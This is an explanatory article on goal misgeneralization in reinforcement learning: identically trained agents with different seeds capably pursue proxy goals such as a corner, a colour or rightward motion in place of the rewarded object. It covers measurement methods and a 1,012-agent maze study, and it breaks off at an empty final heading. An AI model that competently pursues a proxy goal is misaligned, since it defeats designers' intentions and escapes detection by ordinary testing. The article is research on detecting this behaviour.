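# Measuring how learned goals vary between identically trained agents

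## What does it mean for identically trained agents to learn different goals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, the pixels on the screen) and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given an observation. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, often with millions of weights, which the training algorithm gradually adjusts so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The designer chooses the reward and the algorithm but does not write the policy by hand, so nobody specifies what the agent will pursue in a situation that training did not contain.

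Two agents trained in the same way can earn the same reward in training and then pursue different goals. Identically trained agents share a training recipe but have different seeds. The recipe is everything the designer fixes before training: the network architecture, the algorithm and its hyperparameters, the environment or data distribution, and the reward. A random number generator makes other choices, such as the network's initial weights and which game levels the agent plays. The seed is the number the generator starts from. A run is one complete training of one agent from one seed.

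### Goal misgeneralization

Agents often fail in unfamiliar conditions, frequently because they lose competence and get stuck or wander. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a reward other than the one its designer set. The intended goal is the designer's target, and a proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training but diverges from the intended goal elsewhere.

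*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can fail either by losing its skills or by using them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, a partner bot visited them in the correct order, so the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept the view normal but swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and repeatedly incurred penalties. It scored much worse than the roughly zero it would have scored by doing nothing, which is why the distinction between the two failures interests people who worry about more powerful systems.

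Langosco and colleagues also gave the definition a mathematical form. They take the path that an agent follows and ask which of two explanations makes it more probable. On the "agent" explanation, something aiming at a reward produced the path, and one averages over the candidate rewards *R*:

p_agt(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) · η(R),

where η(R) is the prior weight on each reward. On the "device" explanation, some fixed rule with no aim produced it, and one averages over rules in the same way. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and the agent explanation wins on average. In a small grid world the test worked as it should. For a policy that walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable). For a policy that had memorized one route and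 moved at random elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation won.

Langosco and colleagues concede that the sums in their formal test quickly become intractable in large environments, and their definition sets no threshold for "low" reward. One candidate threshold comes from *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which counts an outcome as detrimental when it is worse than deploying no agent. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. Without that condition, an agent that cannot do what its designer wanted might count as having the wrong goal. The two definitions should rarely disagree in the mazes described next, since walking to one square takes much the same skill as walking to another.

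### The coin, the cheese and the yellow line

Research on this subject repeatedly uses three set-ups from Langosco and colleagues. All three adapt games from Procgen, a suite that generates a new level for each episode (one play from start to finish), so that an agent cannot succeed just by memorizing moves.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a side-scrolling level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When the researchers placed it at random at test time, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as well as before. It had learned something like "move right". When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents did far better at test.

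The second game is a maze seen from above, in which the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it, the agent still went to that corner.

In the remaining set-up, the agent learns to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The test maze contains a red line and a yellow gem instead, so the agent must follow either shape or colour. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things. The training reward was the same for both goals.

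Langosco and colleagues reported that behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several seeds. The main evidence for the opposite finding later came from the yellow-line maze. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that changing only the seed could change which object an agent preferred.

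### Underspecification

The usual explanation for why the seed matters is underspecification, a term that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) popularized. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that perform equally well on data like the training data. If the procedure responds only to that performance, which of these models it returns is arbitrary.

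Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 10 infectious days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The pair their fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D, and drawing that value from a different distribution changed the distribution of forecasts.

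Large networks behave similarly. The same researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed. The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. This experiment measured accuracy and not goals directly, but the same mechanism applies to goals, because "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward in every training maze with the cheese in the corner.

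D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a misleading cue helps in training, so the best-scoring model has to use it. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. A structural failure should appear in every run. When training is underspecified, a model without the defect would have scored just as well, so runs can differ.

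Identically trained agents need not learn different goals. Shah and colleagues name two things that decide which of several equally good functions training reaches: random effects, such as the initial weights, and the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. If "move right" is much easier to learn than "find the coin", nearly every run may end up moving right, although either would have earned the reward. Agreement among a handful of seeds may therefore reflect only a strong bias, and does not show that the reward determined the goal. Finding out how much chance makes runs differ and how much bias makes them alike requires training many agents.

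### Levels that separate two goals

Only some situations can reveal which goal an agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines these situations precisely for a pair of goals, one true and one proxy. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with a particular wall layout, starting square and cheese position. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible score on the true goal by more than a chosen margin.

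In the cheese example, when the cheese is in the corner, the quickest way to the corner is also the quickest way to the cheese, so watching an agent can't show which one it seeks. If the cheese is on the far side of the maze instead, a corner-seeker and a cheese-seeker take different paths at the first junction. But moving the cheese doesn't always help. If it lies on the only path to the corner, a corner-seeker will reach it as early as a cheese-seeker would, so the level still doesn't distinguish them.

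The same classification explains how a proxy goal can survive training that contains some evidence against it. Suppose that one training level in a hundred is distinguishing and that scores on each level run from 0 to 1. A policy that ignores the cheese and always walks to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training stops short of the best possible score, and if it tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, the corner-seeking policy is an acceptable result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the training's tolerance, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy on every level. In their experiments, agents trained on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution kept going to the corner until roughly 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the cheese normally sat on a dish and the proxy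 was "go to the dish", agents stopped pursuing the proxy when about 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere.

The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. The proof does not model inductive bias or indicate what fraction of training runs would learn the proxy.

### A recipe as a distribution over goals

The proxy share, the fraction of runs that yield an agent pursuing the proxy goal, is a property of the recipe. If we train many agents with the same recipe but different random seeds, and observe which goals they pursue on distinguishing levels, each goal will turn up with some frequency. In this sense a recipe defines a probability distribution over learned goals. Each run is one draw from that distribution, and the proxy share is one summary of it. The epidemic forecasts had the same form, where a distribution of starting points produced a distribution of forecasts.

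Training a single agent can prove that a recipe is able to produce a particular goal, but it reveals little about how often the recipe does so. This limits even large, careful studies. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents on 190 different sequences of tasks and found clear regularities, including that shape tends to drive an agent's later choices more than colour. However, they used a single seed for each agent. The patterns across many recipes are well supported, but the preferences of an agent from any particular recipe might be different if it were trained again. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour may be true of one trained checkpoint and fail when the model is retrained with another seed.

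If 5% of identically trained agents learn a proxy goal, a team that trains and tests a single prototype will see nothing wrong 19 times in 20. If the team then retrains with a new seed before release, it will have tested a different agent from the one it ships, and the new agent may have learned the proxy. Testing the released agent helps only if the tests include a level where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, and someone has to think of the proxy to include such a level.

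### What counts as a goal

So far "goal" has referred to behaviour, and the experiments on variation use the word that way. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or desires it. Brown and Young put an agent in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They then gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs they had held back, though nothing in training had required consistent preferences between objects. An agent's choices between objects are evidently regular enough for "goal" to be a useful description of them.

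Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measurement can settle which goal an agent has, because a goal can always be stated more finely. A mouse that walks to the cheese, for example, might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Results from CoinRun partly support their argument. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same behaviour in the ordinary test, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This test separated two goals that had looked like one, and a finer test might split "move right" as well. The objection has less force if researchers ask only which of two stated goals an agent's behaviour fits on a stated set of levels. That question has an answer, and they can ask it in the same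 form about a thousand agents.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats goals as representations that control behaviour and combine flexibly with knowledge of the world. On this view, an agent's choices are evidence about its goal, but the goal itself is a representation inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, given strong assumptions. These include optimal utility maximization and perfect generalization to new environments, neither of which trained maze agents achieve.

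Whether these networks represent the rewarded object internally seems to vary with the game. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, and the distance to the cheese partly predicted which. Eleven of the 128 channels in one of the network's middle layers tracked the cheese's position, and the researchers could often send the mouse to a spot of their choosing by changing one activation out of 32,768. An agent that walks past the cheese may therefore still be able to locate it. For CoinRun, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin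 at all. A behavioural test would label both agents as ignoring the object their designers rewarded, even though the maze agent has the cheese available as a target and the CoinRun agent may not have the coin available in the same way.

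## How is one agent's goal turned into a number?

Comparing the goals of many agents requires one number per agent, measured the same way for all of them. The usual choice is the preference score, the fraction of test episodes on distinguishing levels in which the agent goes for a given goal.

### The preference score

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested all their yellow-line agents on the same 1,000 mazes, which they had set aside for testing. Each maze held two objects, such as a yellow gem and a red line, and they recorded which one the agent reached first. An agent that reached the gem first in 730 mazes would score 73% for the gem.

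In the original mazes, one object could block the only path to the other, so an agent might have to touch an object it was not seeking. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rewrote the maze generator to remove dead ends, so that an agent could always reach either object without touching the other. They also ended the episode when the agent touched either object, so the first contact determined the result.

Every agent faced the same mazes because mazes differ in how much they favour one object. If the gem is two squares from the start and the line is ten squares away, a nearly indifferent agent will probably take the gem. If each agent had faced its own random mazes, some of the differences between agents would have come from the mazes.

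The standard error of a score *p* over *n* episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score near 50%, it is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 episodes, so scores of 49% and 51% are indistinguishable. With 100 episodes it is 5 points. This error reflects only the choice of test mazes and any randomness in the agent's moves. Running more episodes measures one agent's score more precisely but gives no information about how an agent trained with another seed would score.

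With many candidate goals, the number of pairs grows quickly. The 24 objects that Brown and Young tested make 276 pairs. In the model behind their single score per object, the probability that the agent picks object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the two objects' scores. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. An agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must therefore pick A over C 88% of the time, and an agent whose preferences run in a circle cannot fit the model. The roughly 90% success on held-back pairs concerns only which object the agent picked more often. A prediction of 55% counts as correct even if the true rate is 95%.

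### Accidental contact

An agent can also touch an object by accident. To find out how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran an agent in mazes that contained a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. They therefore treat a score of 80% as a full preference, not as a sign that the agent wanted the other object one time in five.

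Scores can exceed the 80% mark. Some agents trained to reach a red line scored above 80% for it when the other object was a blue or green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek interpret these scores as avoidance, and suggest that the agents may have perceived the other lines as walls. A very high score may therefore combine attraction to one object with avoidance of the other. The 20% figure also applies only to their 5 × 5 mazes and has to be measured again if the maze changes.

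In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues computed how often a policy would hit the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even the agents that had always seen the coin at the end of the level in training missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicts. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline, a policy that chose at random among three rightward moves. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, their trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the random policy 55.50%. Without the baseline, the agent would appear to seek the coin in more than half of the levels.

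The remaining gap of 3.6 points is more than ten standard errors, so sampling noise does not explain it. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent survives longer because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava. If so, their baseline is too low, since a policy that dies early passes fewer coins. The invisible-coin baseline avoids this by keeping the agent's skills and removing only the coin.

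A small error in the baseline can greatly change comparisons between agents. Armstrong and colleagues also tested an agent trained with their own method for correcting its goal, and it got the coin 71.70% of the time. Its gain over the 55.50% baseline was more than four times the standard agent's. If a competent agent that ignores coins would hit them 58% of the time, the ratio would be about twelve.

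### Capability

A preference score of 50% can come from a skilled agent that likes both objects equally or from an unskilled one that reaches them by chance. To tell these cases apart, Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured capability as the mean length of the test episodes. Their trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took 96. They plotted each agent's preference against its episode length. An agent at 50% that averages 4 steps is competent and has no clear preference, but a 50% score gives no evidence of a goal if the agent averages 96.

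Even a random agent usually reaches an object before the 500-step limit, so a preference score alone does not show whether an agent has lost its skills. Episode length is also incomplete evidence, because an agent can finish quickly without seeing a target. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects invisible, some agents still finished in 38 steps on average, so they must have had some efficient way of searching the maze.

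The mean can also be misleading. Suppose that an agent finishes 60% of the mazes in 4 steps and gets stuck in the other 40% until the 500-step limit. Its mean is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 500 = 202 steps, worse than random, but its median is 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that such cases were rare. Reporting the median, or the share of episodes finished, would reveal them.

The preference score also depends on whether unfinished episodes are counted. If an agent reaches the gem in 54% of episodes, the line in 6% and neither in 40%, its score for the gem is 54% when all episodes are counted but 90% when only finished ones are. Brown and Young avoid the ambiguity by recording "neither" as a third outcome.

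Another approach adjusts the score for the agent's capabilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1, so an agent with weak capabilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully. The researchers have to measure the capabilities separately, and a score above 1 means they underestimated them.

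### Objects the agent cannot see

Langosco and colleagues' agent went to the yellow gem rather than the red line in 89% of tests, but in many of those mazes it may not have been able to see the line. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which leaves each square of the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 random levels and found that shrinking erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about a fifth. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

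A rough calculation shows how much visibility could affect the score. If the two objects vanish independently, the agent sees only the gem in 40% of mazes, only the line in 10%, both in 40% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference would head for the only object it could see and otherwise reach either one equally often, scoring 40 + 20 + 5 = 65% for the gem. An agent that always chose the gem when it saw both would score 85%. The measured 89% is much closer to the second score, so visibility probably does not explain the whole result, although the agent could see both objects and choose between them in only about 40% of the mazes.

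Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original evidence relatively weak for this reason. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes where both stayed visible. The first agent they trained on the new version still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

How an object appears to the agent can also change which goal it learns. In the maze with cheese on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture. They marked the dish's position in six layers of the grid and the cheese's in only one, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they marked the dish in only one layer, all their training methods became fairly robust to the proxy of following the dish, even when few training levels separated the cheese from the dish. A proxy share measured in such a maze therefore depends partly on how the designers encoded the objects.

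### Agents and devices

Preference and capability scores assume that the researcher has already named the candidate goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a test of whether a path looks goal-directed at all. It is the source of the "agent" and "device" explanations in Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

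P(agent | path) = p_agt(path) / (p_agt(path) + p_dev(path)).

To compute p_agt, the test assumes that an agent with a given goal takes a best move toward it with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. It then averages the path's probability over all values of ε from 0 to 1 and over all the goals. Suppose a path has ten steps, each the only best move toward a particular square. The average of (1 − ε)^10 is 1/11, so if there are 300 possible goal squares, each equally likely beforehand, the path has a probability of at least 1/3,300 under the agent explanation. Choosing among four directions at random would produce the same path about once in a million tries. In this test, a device reacts only to its previous move and the type of square in front of it.

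The table gives the negative log probabilities (lower is better) for all four kinds of path that Langosco and colleagues tested in their 20 × 20 grid world.

| Policy | Agent explanation | Device explanation | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized one route, otherwise moves at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
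| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The policy that walks to the wrong place and the policy that walks to the right one both score 0.9999 on the test, because both are aiming at something. Telling them apart requires the test reward, or applying Bayes' rule again to find which goal best explains the path. Langosco and colleagues generated all four kinds of path from written rules, such as "take the shortest route to this square". The table therefore shows that the formula can identify clear-cut cases, but applying it to a trained network's less regular behaviour is harder.

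The result also depends on which agents and devices the researcher allows. Orseau and colleagues studied a path that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The device explanation scored 64.5, where lower scores are better. The agent explanation scored 30.3 when agents could switch goals, but 92.1 when they had to keep one goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the probability as subjective, relative to the observer's background knowledge.

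*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small grid worlds. Langosco and colleagues add that it is generally hard to choose a useful prior over goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) objects more fundamentally that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and it questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

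*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses chance as the baseline instead of devices. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69, and so does one that always goes away from it, because its choices are just as predictable from the cheese's position. The measure also depends on where the agent spends its time, so two almost identical policies can get very different values if different first steps take them to different parts of the environment. This is another reason to test all agents on the same levels.

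### Proxy return and maps of goal positions

In larger studies, researchers can score the agent's behaviour with two reward functions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the return (the total reward per episode, with later rewards counting slightly less) on 256 levels, most of them distinguishing. They also scored the agents with a proxy reward that they had never used in training, such as one point for reaching the corner for the first time.

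A low true return alone could mean that the agent was incapable. A low true return combined with a high proxy return on the same levels and a high true return on non-distinguishing levels indicates that the agent was capable and pursued the proxy. In a third environment, where agents collect keys to open chests, no simple proxy reward was available, so the researchers counted the keys that the agent carried. At most three chests were within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

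Unlike the two preference scores for a pair of objects, the two returns need not trade off. In the corner maze, reaching the corner does not end the episode, so an agent can visit the corner, then fetch the cheese, and score well on both. With the researchers' discount of 0.999 per step, a 30-step detour would reduce its true return by only about 3%. Even a perfect agent cannot average a return of 1, because walls cut the cheese off completely in about 7% of the randomly generated mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used agents trained only on levels with randomly placed cheese to indicate the highest return one could expect.

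An average over levels can hide where an agent fails. To find these failures, the maze layout and starting square were kept fixed while the cheese was placed in each of 122 positions in turn, and each position was coloured by the agent's return. Some maps showed blind spots, positions where the agent did badly. Each map covers a single trained agent, the first of eight seeds, and another run might have different blind spots.

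Scoring an agent on two named goals can also miss a third. Mini and colleagues expected their maze agent to combine two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner, and at first dismissed behavior that didn't fit as exceptions. They later concluded that its goals were richer than those two. Recording where the agent ended each episode, as well as whether it reached the cheese, would make such cases easier to find.

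### A scale or a set of classes

The preference score runs continuously from 0 to 100%, but calculating the proxy share requires deciding whether each agent pursues the proxy. Any cut-off will misclassify some agents. If the cut-off is 50% and an agent's true rate of pursuing the proxy is 52%, its measured score will fall below the cut-off about one time in ten with 1,000 test episodes and about one time in three with 100. If the true rate is 60%, an error is practically impossible with 1,000 episodes.

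If accidental contacts mean that agents with a full preference score 80% on average, then 80% is an especially poor cut-off because it will reject about half of those agents by chance. A cut-off of 70% would keep nearly all of them.

The choice of cutoff matters little if few agents score near it, but otherwise it can determine the result. For example, if 60 of 100 agents score 80% for the proxy, 20 score 55% and 20 score 20%, a cutoff of 50% gives a proxy share of 80%, while a cutoff of 60% gives a share of 60%. Publishing the continuous scores lets readers try other cutoffs.

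Misclassification distorts small shares most. If a recipe yields the proxy goal in 10 runs out of 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 1% of the other 990 agents, the count rises to about 20, doubling the estimated share. Testing agents near the cutoff on more levels reduces these errors, though halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. More episodes won't help classify a capable agent whose true rate is 50%, so such agents need a separate category. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found several among their first 100.

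## What did the study of over 1,000 maze agents find?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that identically trained agents could capably pursue different objects, and that how often their choices differed depended on which objects the test offered. They trained 1,012 agents in six groups, varying only the random seed within each group, and ran more than 10 million test episodes. Their study still appears to be the largest published one that trains many agents to see how goals vary with the seed.

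| Object the agent learned to reach | Background | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Nine textures | 100 |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Black | 100 |
| White line | Black | 512 |

### The design

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the code that Langosco and colleagues used, in which mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. One training run in those mazes took about 40 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor). A run in their simplified 5 × 5 mazes took about 40 GPU-minutes, mainly because the agent needed much less experience to learn the task. All 1,012 runs took roughly 675 GPU-hours, or four weeks on one processor. In the original mazes, they would have taken more than four and a half years.

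The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their network used the IMPALA design, which scans the image with small learned filters. It had no memory, so the agent chose each move from the current image alone. Reaching the line earned 10 points, the only reward, and ended the episode. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained every agent for 10 million steps so that all of them would finish learning the task. Each pair of objects was a separate test on the 1,000 held-out mazes.

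### One group of agents, three tests

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with the game's usual textured backgrounds. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem, though several capable agents had no preference. This largely agrees with what Langosco and colleagues found in the original maze.

When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same 100 agents preferred the green line, while others still preferred the yellow gem. For example, Agent-3016 and Agent-3472, whose numbers are their seeds, were both fully capable, but the first preferred the line and the second preferred the gem. With a blue line, every agent preferred the gem, although some were less capable.

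Agreement between seeds therefore depends partly on the test. If Ramanauskas and Şimşek had tested only the red line, they could have concluded that this recipe reliably produces agents that follow colour. Testing one extra pair of objects revealed the differences between agents, and training more agents without that test would not have helped much.

### The colour-channel explanation

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the disagreement to how the agent receives colour. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue, so a yellow line on a black background is equally bright in red and green and invisible in blue. An agent can find the line through either the red or the green channel and get the same training reward.

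The choice matters once the colours change. The table shows what an agent relying on a single channel would see on a black background.

| Test | Agent using only red | Agent using only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both objects | Only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Only the gem | Both objects |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Only the gem | Only the gem |
| Red line or green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

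The colours in the textured backgrounds are not spread evenly over the three channels, which can make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red and green lines had given such different results. They replaced the textures with plain black, trained 100 new agents and tested them on 14 pairings. The red-line and green-line tests then gave much more similar results, as expected if the textures had caused the difference.

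When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered the new agents a red line and a green line, the group split roughly evenly. Many agents had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels. The agents that preferred the red line lost some skill, while those that preferred the green line did not. The researchers think the colour of the maze walls or the mouse may explain this.

If the channel explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because an agent that relies on green can't see a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression, using each agent's preference for the green line to predict its preference for the yellow gem. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second (R² = 0.56), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75.

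Most of the other 44% must come from real differences between agents, or from a relationship that isn't a straight line, because the standard error of each score is at most 1.6 points while the agents' scores differed by tens of points. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe the link as reasonably strong but weaker than they expected. Their abstract attributes the agents' behaviour to the choice of channel, but the regression supports the more cautious claim in their conclusion, that the choice explains only part of it.

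They also trained two groups on grey backgrounds, where every line is visible in all three channels. A yellow line on grey, for example, is brighter than its surroundings in red and green and darker in blue. The difference between the red and green lines disappeared again, as they expected. But many more agents lost their skill, so these groups are weaker evidence about goals.

### What the channels leave unexplained

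The green channel alone does not seem to explain even the clearest case. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in that channel, so an agent using only that brightness would have no reason to prefer either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek nevertheless propose that the agents relying on the green channel are the ones that choose the green line. If so, those agents must also be responding to the line's shape or size, or to the red that only the gem contains.

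Agent-8894, from the group with black backgrounds, is an exception to the regression. Because it preferred the green line to the red line, the regression predicted that it would prefer the yellow gem to the red line, but it chose the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned both shape and colour, and that its preference for the line shape was stronger than its preference for green.

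One hundred agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line appeared only in the red channel, so the agents had no choice of channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half pursued the gem. In the red channel, the two objects are equally bright and the yellow line looks exactly like the training line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain the split.

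One possible cause is the green in the yellow line. Some agents in this group seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they perceived them as walls. An agent that avoids green might also avoid a yellow line, while an agent that ignores green would go to it for its shape. Nobody has tested this, though recolouring the walls and retraining the agents would be fairly quick at 40 minutes a run.

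The channels also don't explain why some of the yellow-line agents lost skill when the alternative to the gem was a blue line. The gem was as visible as in the other tests, and a blue line on a black background should be invisible to an agent that uses the red or green channel.

### The 512 white-line agents

After seeing odd points in many of their plots, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a larger group of 512 agents and looked for rare behaviour among them. They chose a white line on a black background because white is bright in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to learn the same task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and mean episode length for each pair, giving 22 numbers per agent. They searched these numbers by sorting them and by using clustering and outlier-detection tools.

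The table lists all the outliers they named, including two from other groups. All of these agents trained on black backgrounds.

| Agent | Learned to reach | Unusual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 439 | White line | Strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while highly capable, the only one of the 512 to do so |
| 56 and 3824 | White line | Did not prefer the white line to a yellow line, apparently ignoring the blue channel |
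| 410 | White line | Very strongly preferred the blue line, and stayed capable when choosing between red and green lines |
| 1278 | White line | Very strongly preferred the blue line, but lost its skill when choosing between red and green lines |
| 2505 | White line | Had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test |
| 9986 | White line | Had no colour preference, but was much less capable with lines visible in only one channel |
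| 2875 | White line | Did worse than a random agent when both lines were visible in only one channel, and strongly preferred purple lines |
| 9510 | White line | Lost much of its skill when the maze held two white lines |
| 6406 | White line | Slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan |
| 8894 | Yellow line | Preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem |
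| 1983 | Red line | Slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, and capably went for a blue line over a green one |

Colour channels help explain some of these cases. Agent-1278 behaved as if it relied on the blue channel alone, since it could not find red or green lines, which are invisible in that channel. Agent-410 preferred blue just as strongly but could evidently use another channel when blue was missing. Agent-1983 is much harder to explain. Its training goal appeared only in the red channel, where a blue line is invisible, yet it pursued a blue line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask why it learned to do this but do not offer an answer.

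Agent-6406's circular preference is probably noise, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek say, because its preferences were all between 45% and 50%. A simple calculation supports their explanation. If an agent is indifferent between three colours, each of its three measured preferences is equally likely to go either way. Two of the eight possible combinations are circular, so about a quarter of indifferent agents would show a circular preference by chance.

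Not all the outliers pursued an unusual goal. Agents 2875 and 9510 stand out mainly because they lost their skill. Agent-2505 may even have learned the intended goal, if the designer wanted an agent that reaches lines of any colour. Agent-439 is the clearest example of a capable agent with an unusual goal.

Most of the capable agents in this group of 512 seem to have learned something about the line besides its colour, most likely its shape. Agents 56 and 3824 stood out because they did not prefer the white line to the yellow line, which implies that nearly all the others did. White differs from yellow only in the blue channel, so the others were responding to blue. If they had responded only to colour, they would also have preferred the white gem to the yellow line, because the gem is bright in blue and the line is not. But Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent with a strong preference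 for that gem.

### How far the findings go

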